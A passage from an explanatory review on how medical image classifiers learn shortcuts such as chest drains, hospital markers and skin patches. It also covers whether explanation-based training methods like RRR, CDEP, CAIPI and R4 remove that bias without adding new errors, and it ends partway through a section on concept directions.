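# Correcting medical classifiers through their explanations: whether it removes bias without adding new errors

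## What a shortcut is and what counts as correcting it

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns the probability that the patient has a given disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples instead of writing diagnostic rules. A network can reach the right answer for a reason no doctor would accept. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of skin photographs in which band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so networks come to associate the two. A shortcut is a feature like the band-aid, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A valid feature is one that a clinician would accept as evidence for the diagnosis, such as the lesion's colour pattern.

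Since 2017, some researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by using explanations of a network's answers. Software shows which parts of an image influenced the answer, a person marks the parts that should have had no influence, and developers retrain the network not to use those parts. The approach takes its name from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Judging whether it removes bias without adding new errors requires knowing how shortcuts get into a network and what counts as removing one.

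### How a network learns a shortcut

A network has adjustable settings called weights, often several million of them. During training, a program feeds the network an image, compares the output with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images. The loss does not depend on which part of the image produced the answer. If a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray separates the sick from the healthy, the network can lower the loss as much by using the marker as by using the lungs.

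Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect with drawings of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. They compare this to the principle of least effort in linguistics. Training tends to settle on the easiest rule to learn, and once a simple rule works, the standard loss does little to make the network learn more. A bigger dataset rarely helps, because more images from the same sources usually contain the same regularity.

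Developers usually test a network by holding back a random part of their data, training on the rest, and reporting accuracy on the held-back part. This catches a network that has memorised its training images, but it cannot catch a shortcut, because the held-back images come from the same hospitals and scanners and reflect the same clinical habits. Developers also use held-back images to choose between candidate models, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that a network relying on a shortcut therefore keeps its high score during model selection.

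The weakness appears under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, illustrate this shift with an extreme case in which a correlation is positive in the training data and negative in the test data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case (here, a patient who died) above a random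 healthy one (here, a survivor). An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients the wrong way round.

The project also tried a program that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed admission. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the network on patients because nobody could see what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women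 might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might rate them as low-risk too.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more transparent model to 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, along with a few curves for pairs of features, so an expert can inspect and redraw each one. The asthma pattern came back, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. (Ross and colleagues cite this case as a motivation for their method, but they describe the model as predicting readmission to hospital. It predicted death.)

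Unlike a band-aid, asthma is medically relevant, but the model treated it as lowering a patient's risk when it actually increases that risk. A model corrected to ignore asthma would still fail to account for this danger. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so an edit that makes the model safer will tend to lower its score on them.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

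Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Because of this difference, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

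A network trained on both of those hospitals scored 0.931 on held-back images from the same two, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 for NIH patients. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all come from the same one, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the two hospitals apart.

When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training and testing at a single hospital would not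 avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient images from emergency department images without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner and had different rates of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in disease rates caused the effect by drawing new training sets of equal size that differed only in those rates. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUCs there are imprecise, but the models trained on the four unbalanced sets all did worse there than the one trained on the balanced set.

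Newer and larger networks still encode which medical centre an image came from. Foundation models are networks pretrained on very large image collections and then adapted to many tasks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten such models for pathology slides, in which the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites a later extension to 20 models and 34 centres. A model can encode the centre without relying on it for a diagnosis, but the information did affect results in the experiments of *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), where diagnostic accuracy fell steadily as the correlation between centre and label grew.

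### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images, 500 of them from diseased patients, and technicians have put a tag on most of those 500. One model uses only the tag, while another uses only the lungs and is right 90% of the time in every group.

| Group | Images | Tag reader correct | Lung reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tag | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Healthy, no tag | 490 | 490 | 441 |
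| Diseased, no tag | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Healthy, tag | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 900 (90%) |

The tag reader is eight percentage points more accurate than the lung reader, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose it. Its AUC is also 0.98. But it is wrong about every patient in the two small groups. At another hospital, where half the patients have the disease and the tag is unrelated to it, the tag reader's accuracy drops to 50%, while the lung reader's stays at 90%.

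Real networks come close to this. A chest drain is a tube used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so it shows up in many X-rays of patients with the condition. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on X-rays in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and most of the other patients had none. The AUC was 0.995 on test images that showed both drain and disease or neither, but 0.226, far worse than guessing, on images that showed only one of the two. The test set had only 100 images, but the result was stable over ten training runs. Two medical foundation models did better on the images with only one of the two, with AUCs of 0.568 and 0.642, but these were still well below their AUCs of about 0.9 on the other images.

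### Attribution maps and masks

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is an image that shows how much each pixel influenced a model's output. A simple way to make one is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a classifier that relies on a tag in the image rather than on the lungs, the map would be bright over the tag and dark over the lungs.

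A mask is an image region that a person has marked as relevant, or irrelevant, to the diagnosis. To compare a map with a mask, researchers often keep only the brightest part of the map and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if an expert's mask and the bright part of the map each cover 400 pixels and share 200, they cover 600 in total, so the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33.

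Masks suit some artefacts better than others. Pahde and colleagues distinguish objects with a clear location, such as rulers, from slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. These shifts have no outline to draw. An artefact can also lie on top of the diseased tissue, and masking it out may then remove evidence needed to classify the image.

### Artefacts and patient groups

Writers on medical AI use "bias" to mean either a model's reliance on an image artefact, such as a tag, a drain or a scanner's colour cast, or a difference in its error rates between groups of patients. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that chest X-ray models would wrongly label Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang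 and colleagues, 2024) found gaps of up to 30% between age groups in the rate at which models missed disease.

The two problems overlap when a model uses group membership itself as the shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal features carried more information about patients' age, race or sex also tended to have larger gaps between groups. An annotator cannot mark a patient's sex as a region of an image, and the cues to it may be invisible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes Alzheimer's disease classifiers that rely on signs of sex and race that people cannot see in brain scans.

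They also overlap when an artefact is more common in one group than in another. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) examined why pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women. In one dataset, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had a chest drain, against 14.7% of women. When the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the significant difference in performance disappeared. Differences in patients' other illnesses could explain part of the gap, and some of the drain labels came from non-experts, but the drain looks like the main cause. Removing an artefact might well remove a group bias in a case like this, but it won't always, because group gaps can also come from noisy labels, too few patients of one kind, or a disease that is harder to see in some people.

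### Four tests for a correction

"Fixing bias without new errors" can mean several things, so the phrase needs to be split into claims that someone can check. A correction succeeds fully only if it passes all four of these tests:

1. Accuracy rises where the shortcut misleads. In the worked example these are the 20 patients whose tag points the wrong way. A common measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining disease label and shortcut label, which is 0% for the tag reader. Researchers may also insert the artefact into test images of every class and report the accuracy there as biased accuracy.

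2. Accuracy holds on clean images, meaning images without the shortcut. This clean accuracy shows whether the model has kept its valid features. The overall score on the original test set is a poor substitute, because replacing the tag reader with the lung reader lowers that score from 98% to 90% and is still an improvement. The clean set also needs enough diseased patients. Of the 500 untagged images in the example, 490 show healthy people, so a model that calls everyone healthy gets 98% of them right.

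3. No patient group or other shortcut gets worse. A network that can no longer use the metal token still has the rest of the X-ray from which to recognise the hospital. Improvements on one measure can also cost something on another. When Yang and colleagues narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups, the predicted probabilities in some tasks became less equally reliable across those groups. This is the hardest test to complete, since researchers can check only the groups and artefacts that someone has thought to label.

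4. The gain holds at unseen hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared many models on fairness between patient groups, at the hospital that supplied the training data and elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, the models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Their corrections did not use explanations, but the same check applies to those that do.

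A higher IoU does not count as a correction here, because IoU measures whether the explanation looks right, and it is disputed whether better-looking explanations lead to better diagnoses.

A classifier that succeeds at unseen hospitals must still pass the other tests, because some shortcuts exist everywhere. Doctors in every hospital treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that only detects drains could score well at all of them. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model might miss patients in an emergency department, who have not yet received a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without them, which come from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

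## The case for correcting a classifier through its explanations

Training labels show which patients have a collapsed lung, but not that a chest drain is a treatment rather than a sign of the disease. A radiologist can add this information by marking the drain in the image, and Ross and colleagues proposed a way to use such marks during training. They argue that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then forcing the explanation to match expert knowledge should also change the behaviour.

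The argument is strongest when the explanation is the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel and is the basis of the simplest attribution maps. Software calculates the gradient from the same function that produces the diagnosis, so it describes exactly how the model responds to very small changes in an image. If the gradient at the drain's pixels were zero for every possible image, changing those pixels could never change the output, so the model could not use the drain. But training can check the gradient only at the training images, so the method's success depends on how well the correction carries over to other images.

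### The loss function

The method, known as RRR after the paper's title, adds one term to the usual loss. For a single image, the loss becomes:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ × Σ(A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ(weight)²

Ross and colleagues call the opening term, which is the ordinary loss, "right answers".

The middle term, "right reasons", is the explanation penalty. The mask A is 1 for each pixel that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for every other pixel. The penalty uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes, which gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. Multiplying this gradient by A sets it to zero outside the marked region. The remaining values are squared and summed, so the term grows when the output is sensitive to marked pixels. An image without a mask adds nothing to the term.

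The final term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights. Many developers already use it because it discourages extreme weights. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two added terms count.

A person could instead mark the relevant pixels, and the loss could reward large gradients there. Ross and colleagues rejected this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. When a model's predicted probability for a diagnosis is already near 100%, changing one pixel barely changes the output, even if that pixel is part of the evidence. A small gradient on the lungs may therefore be fine, while a large gradient on a metal token is always suspect. They also preferred penalizing gradients on pixels marked as irrelevant to deleting those pixels, because people draw masks imprecisely and a penalty still lets the network use a marked pixel if the labels strongly support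 it.

Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-back images would favour a weak correction or none, because those images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal in size. In their tests, this also gave the highest accuracy on data without the misleading pattern, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the labels have little effect on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

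### A model with two features

A hypothetical model with two inputs shows how the penalty behaves. The first input, x₁, is a measurement of the lungs, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the image has a tag and 0 if not. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts the total into a probability of disease, p, with the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The two classes have log-probabilities log p and log(1 − p). With respect to the tag, the gradient of log p is w₂(1 − p) and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −w₂p. These gradients sum to w₂(1 − 2p), and the penalty is the square of that sum. With w₂ = 2 and p = 0.9, the sum is 2 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56. At p = 0.5, both the sum and the penalty are zero.

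The penalty can therefore be zero even when the model relies on the tag. If a tagged image has p = 0.5, removing the tag would lower the probability to 0.12, yet this image adds nothing to the penalty. This is harmless in such a simple model, because every image shares the same w₂ and the confidently classified images will push it down. In a deep network, the tag's influence can vary from image to image, so a small gradient at the marked images guarantees much less about the others.

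Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking w₂, which is the intended correction, or by moving p towards 0.5, which makes the model less certain about everything. Moving a diseased patient from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the penalty from 2.56 to 0.16 without changing w₂. It also raises the "right answers" term from 0.11 to 0.51, but this discourages the move only if λ₁ is small enough for the increase to matter. For the patient at 0.9, the two terms are equal when λ₁ is about 0.04. Ross and colleagues needed a λ₁ of 1,000 in most of their experiments because the squared gradients in their networks were far smaller.

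### The founding experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on datasets in which they had planted a shortcut. One of these, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits but only 55% on the decoy version, despite 99.6% accuracy in training. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level reached on the ordinary digits.

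The researchers built the Iris-Cancer dataset by joining two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 rows held four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, with the flower's species matching the tumour's diagnosis. A network averaged 92% accuracy on held-back rows, but 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from those rows. When they trained the network with a penalty for relying on the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost identical with and without them. The dataset also gave some support for using input gradients as the explanation, because they showed that the original network relied on the flowers. LIME, a popular method that alters parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, identified a single important feature, which came from the tumours.

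Their third task shows how many marked images a correction may need. The images were 5 × 5 grids of coloured pixels, and two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners had the same colour, or the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. Networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made them switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. When the researchers included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough. With intermediate amounts of feedback, the networks used a mixture of both rules, so a partial correction can leave a shortcut partly in use.

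In all three tasks, the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was, and there was a valid rule good enough to replace it. Chest X-rays may not meet either condition.

### Why marks on some images can correct others

The colour task also suggested that marks can replace labels. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, a network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small, possibly because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

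*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) provides a theory of when such constraints help. The theory assumes that an expert states which explanations are acceptable for each image in a random sample. The paper proves that a model that meets these constraints on the sample will probably come close to meeting them on new images. One part of the margin of error depends on how flexible the model is, and another depends only on the number of images in the sample and the chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the second part is about 0.15 for 100 images and 0.05 for 1,000, on a scale where zero means that the model meets every constraint.

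The constraints also help by ruling out candidate models, which leaves fewer ways to fit the training labels by accident. Pukdee and colleagues derive a bound on such accidental fits. For one idealised kind of data with many features, their bound is about half the standard one if an expert can restrict a linear model's weights to within 30 degrees of a known good direction. Halving the standard bound with more data alone would take four times as many labelled examples.

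Under the same theory, a constraint that is too strict can exclude every good classifier, and no amount of data will fix that. A mask that covers both a ruler and the edge of a tumour could do this. The proof also assumes that new images come from the same source as the marked ones, so it supports the claim that a correction will carry over to other patients at the same hospital, but not that it will still work after a change of scanner.

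### Searching for other explanations

When nobody can draw a mask because the shortcut is unknown, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models. They train the first without a mask, find the features with the largest gradients, and mark those as irrelevant. They then train another model under the penalty, add its most influential features to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models.

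On the colour task, the search found the corner rule, then the top-middle rule, and then nothing useful. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, although the last models in the series sometimes began to use the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later models did worse in training but better on the test data without flowers.

*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) replaced the series with training several models at once. It adds a penalty based on the angle between the models' input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles and largest when they are parallel, so the models have to be accurate while responding to different changes in the input. In both versions an expert still has to recognise the right model, but comparing a few models may be much easier than marking thousands of images.

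### Putting a person in the loop

RRR needs its masks before training, whereas in explanatory interactive learning a person supplies corrections during training. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced this approach with a method called CAIPI. At each step, the program selects an informative example, such as one with an uncertain prediction, and shows a person the predicted label and an explanation from LIME. If both are correct, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have affected the prediction.

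CAIPI uses these marks to create new training examples instead of a penalty. It copies the image, replaces the marked part with random values or with material from another image, and keeps the label. In the model with two features, if two copies of an image differ only in the tag but must receive the same score, then w₂ times the difference in the tag must be zero, so w₂ must be zero. Because the correction is in the data, the method also works for models without gradients.

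Teso and Kersting tested the new examples on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the grey squares to small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the test images was 48% without correction and 82% with one altered copy of each training image. With three or more copies it reached 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. As in most of this research, a program simulated the person's feedback and marked every decoy perfectly. In another experiment, the feedback hardly affected a linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but it clearly changed one that relies on a few.

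They also asked 17 students to watch a simulated model learn a rule about tiny black-and-white images. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations became correct and fell to 12% when they stayed wrong, although the predictions were the same. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) repeated the study with 106 people and also found that wrong explanations reduced trust in a model whose predictions were correct. People can apparently spot a wrong reason when they have been told the right one, which is easier than judging a heatmap of an uncertain diagnosis.

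Schramowski and colleagues then applied the method to a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. They photographed discs of leaf on a nutrient gel with both an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths. A network reached 99% accuracy on the hyperspectral images, but its heatmaps showed that it was identifying infected samples by the gel, even when the leaf had visible spots. The gel's reflectance differed between healthy and infected samples.

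A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers applied this rule to all the images. They also moved the penalty from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, which represents larger visual patterns on a coarse grid. Accuracy on the original hyperspectral images fell from 99% to 95%, but the network now responded to the leaf, often to the disease spots.

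The original test images still contained the telltale gel, so the researchers made two more versions with the background replaced by a uniform value. Correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87% on one version and from 50% to 82% on the other. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, because it improved on images where the shortcut no longer worked. Correction was less successful on the ordinary colour images, where accuracy fell from 89% to 87% and no setting of the penalty made the network fully ignore the background. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the missing wavelengths, which carry much of the information about the leaf. A network is more likely to stop relying on a shortcut when the image contains other information it can use to classify correctly.

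### Skin images with coloured patches

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied the approach to medical images. They used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers wrote a program that found regions whose colour differed strongly from that of the surrounding light skin, instead of asking doctors for masks.

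Their method, CDEP, penalises a different explanation. It follows a chosen group of pixels, here the patch, through the network layer by layer and separates its contribution to the output from that of everything else. The penalty pushes the patch's contribution towards zero. CDEP needs little more memory than ordinary training, whereas RRR needs a lot because it has to calculate how a gradient changes. CDEP can also capture the joint effect of many pixels.

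| Training method | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP performed best, but scored only 0.01 higher than leaving out the images with patches. RRR made the network considerably worse. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients interfered with learning the relevant features, though memory limits also forced them to use small batches and prevented a thorough search for good settings. The main benefit of a correction would be to stop the network from missing a cancer because of a patch, but the test images cannot be used to measure this because no malignant lesion had a patch.

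Experiments with digits show more clearly where the two methods differ. On Decoy MNIST, RRR reached 99.0% accuracy and CDEP 97.2%. When Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour and changed the colours for the test, RRR stayed at 0.2%, the same as the uncorrected classifier, while CDEP reached 31.0%. The same pixels carry the digit's colour and its shape, so a mask cannot separate the two. CDEP partly corrected the classifier by penalising the influence of single pixels, which show colour but not shape.

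The penalty can also make a model rely on a feature more, which matters in cases like asthma and pneumonia. Rieger and colleagues tested this by using court records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. An ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates little, to 44% and 23%. Training it to give race more importance lowered them to 39% and 20% without reducing accuracy.

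### A benchmark of six methods

By 2022, researchers had proposed many such methods and tested them in different ways. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) described all of them as versions of one four-step loop. "Select" chooses the examples to show, "Explain" produces the explanation, "Obtain" collects the person's correction, and "Revise" changes the model. They also compared six methods on the decoy digits, the decoy clothing and the ISIC skin images.

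Three of the six methods are versions of RRR that penalise different explanations. One uses input gradients, another Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer), and the third influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affected the model. The other three are CDEP, CAIPI's altered copies, and HINT, which rewards a network for relying on regions marked as relevant. The table gives test accuracy as a percentage.

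| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR, input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR, Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RRR, influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Altered copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Trained without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

Every method worked on the digits. On the clothing, RRR with input gradients fully removed the effect of the decoy, while HINT removed none of it. HINT rewards attention to the shirt, which does not stop a network from also using the grey square. On the skin images, no method improved accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues had removed the images with patches from this test set, so a network that no longer relied on the patches could improve its accuracy only by learning more about the lesions. The result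 therefore provides no evidence of better diagnosis, but it does not show that the networks still relied on the patches.

Correction did change the classifiers' explanations. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the marked region was highlighted in an attribution map. On the skin images, RRR with Grad-CAM cut this share from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM maps, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% on LIME maps. CDEP lowered the Grad-CAM figure to 5.4%, while the LIME figure rose slightly, to 67.4%. Each method did best on the explanation it had trained on, and different kinds of map sometimes gave conflicting results. An explanation that a method has directly optimised is therefore weak evidence that the method worked.

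A sound method should leave accuracy roughly unchanged when the masks cover arbitrary regions that contain neither the decoy nor the digit. With such masks, CDEP still gained 17.8 percentage points on the digits, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks. Something other than the human feedback must have produced most of that gain, so the cause of CDEP's small advantage on Rieger and colleagues' skin images is also in doubt. Under the arbitrary masks, RRR with influence functions lost 22.1 points, and RRR with input gradients changed by only 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 under correct masks.

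For most methods, masks that covered only half of each decoy worked nearly as well as complete ones. But the altered copies gained only 6.7 points instead of 20 on the digits, because the unmarked half of the decoy remained in every copy. The altered copies also needed many more marked images than RRR, which overcame the decoy with a few dozen. Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way for 50 passes through the data before turning on the correction. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and RRR with influence functions, so developers may be able to repair an existing model without starting again.

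After RRR had reduced the influence of the patches, one heatmap from the skin images highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, a possible shortcut that the researchers had not marked. A person could mark the corners next in an interactive loop, but without such a loop, the correction may just replace one shortcut with another.

### Extending the penalty beyond single images

In the benchmark, the explanation method used to correct a model could stop highlighting the shortcut while other explanation methods still highlighted it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) traces part of the problem to measuring the gradient at a single point. In a deep network, an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter the gradient, so training can make the gradient small at each training image but leave it large for nearly identical images.

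Their method, R4, instead penalises the largest gradient that small changes to the marked pixels can produce. If the gradient stays below some value δ across all these changes, then changing the marked pixels by a total distance ε can change the output by at most about δ × ε. This comes much closer to meeting the condition that would make the original argument valid. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, searching for the most damaging change, or calculating an upper limit on the gradient.

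The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for the version with the upper limit. Decoy DERM contains small skin images with added decoys, and the plant images are a real dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | RRR | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 97.0 / 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 50.3 / 48.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 78.2 / 78.1 |
| ISIC skin images | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 85.4 / 71.5 |
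| Plant images | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

On the ISIC images, RRR improved the result for the worst-off group but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. The network's gradients had become small in the lesion as well as in the marked region, so it was learning little from either. R4 improved both results, although its worst-group result varied by about nine points between runs. These results are the best support for the view that the original idea was sound but its measure of reliance was too weak. R4 also kept its advantage on the decoy digits when Ghitu and colleagues supplied far fewer masks.

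In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) judge penalising explanations less favourably. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained some networks with a loss term that used masks of the clothing to push the input gradients onto it. For others, they used the same masks to make extra training images that showed only the clothing.

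Acting on the gradients raised the share of the attribution map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy with the shortcut randomised by at most 1.6 points. Training on the cut-out images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, most clearly for the squares and for backgrounds that closely matched the label. Neither approach dealt reliably with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

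These averages include weak shortcuts that left little to correct, and the gradient terms covered the whole background instead of just the shortcut, as in Decoy MNIST. Dembinsky and colleagues also did not test R4's stronger penalty. But both approaches used the same masks, so the difference between them came from how each used the human knowledge in training.

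## The case for correcting internal concepts instead of pixels

A mask of a colour cast has to cover the whole image, including the pixels that show the disease, so penalising the network for using masked pixels discourages it from using any part of the image. Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin therefore argue that a correction should act on the network's internal representation of the artefact.

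In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested how badly masks can fail. They used hand X-rays from which a network estimates a child's bone age, and brightened some of the images from one age group so that brightness became a shortcut. Brightening the test images then lowered the accuracy of three uncorrected networks by about 30 percentage points. RRR, with masks that covered the full image, recovered at most about five of those points.

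The group also argues that internal corrections take less work from annotators. For RRR, an annotator has to outline the artefact in an image, but for an internal correction they only have to say whether the image contains it.

### Concepts as directions

A network processes an image in layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activations for one image are a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. If adding a ruler to an image always moves this point in roughly the same direction, that direction represents the ruler inside the network. Researchers call it a concept direction or concept activation vector. A single neuron is usually a less reliable representation, because several neurons may respond to rulers and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

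Computing a concept direction takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Early layers tend to represent colours and edges, and later ones represent objects such as band-aids.
2. Collect images with the artefact and images without it, and label them t = 1 and t = 0.
3. Run the images through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the activations, a. A ruler can lie anywhere in the picture, so Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest value that each feature detector reaches at any position.
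4. Compute the direction, h, that leads from the images without the artefact to those with it.

For the last step, most researchers train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, instead use the covariance between the activations and the label:

h = covariance(a, t) / variance(t)

With a yes-or-no label, this equals the mean activation of the images with the artefact minus the mean activation of those without it.

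### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

A hypothetical layer with two neurons shows the difference. A ruler raises the first neuron's activation by 1 and does not affect the second. Skin tone is unrelated to rulers and shifts both activations by the same amount, s. An image without a ruler has activations (s, s), and an image with one has (1 + s, s). The true ruler direction is (1, 0).

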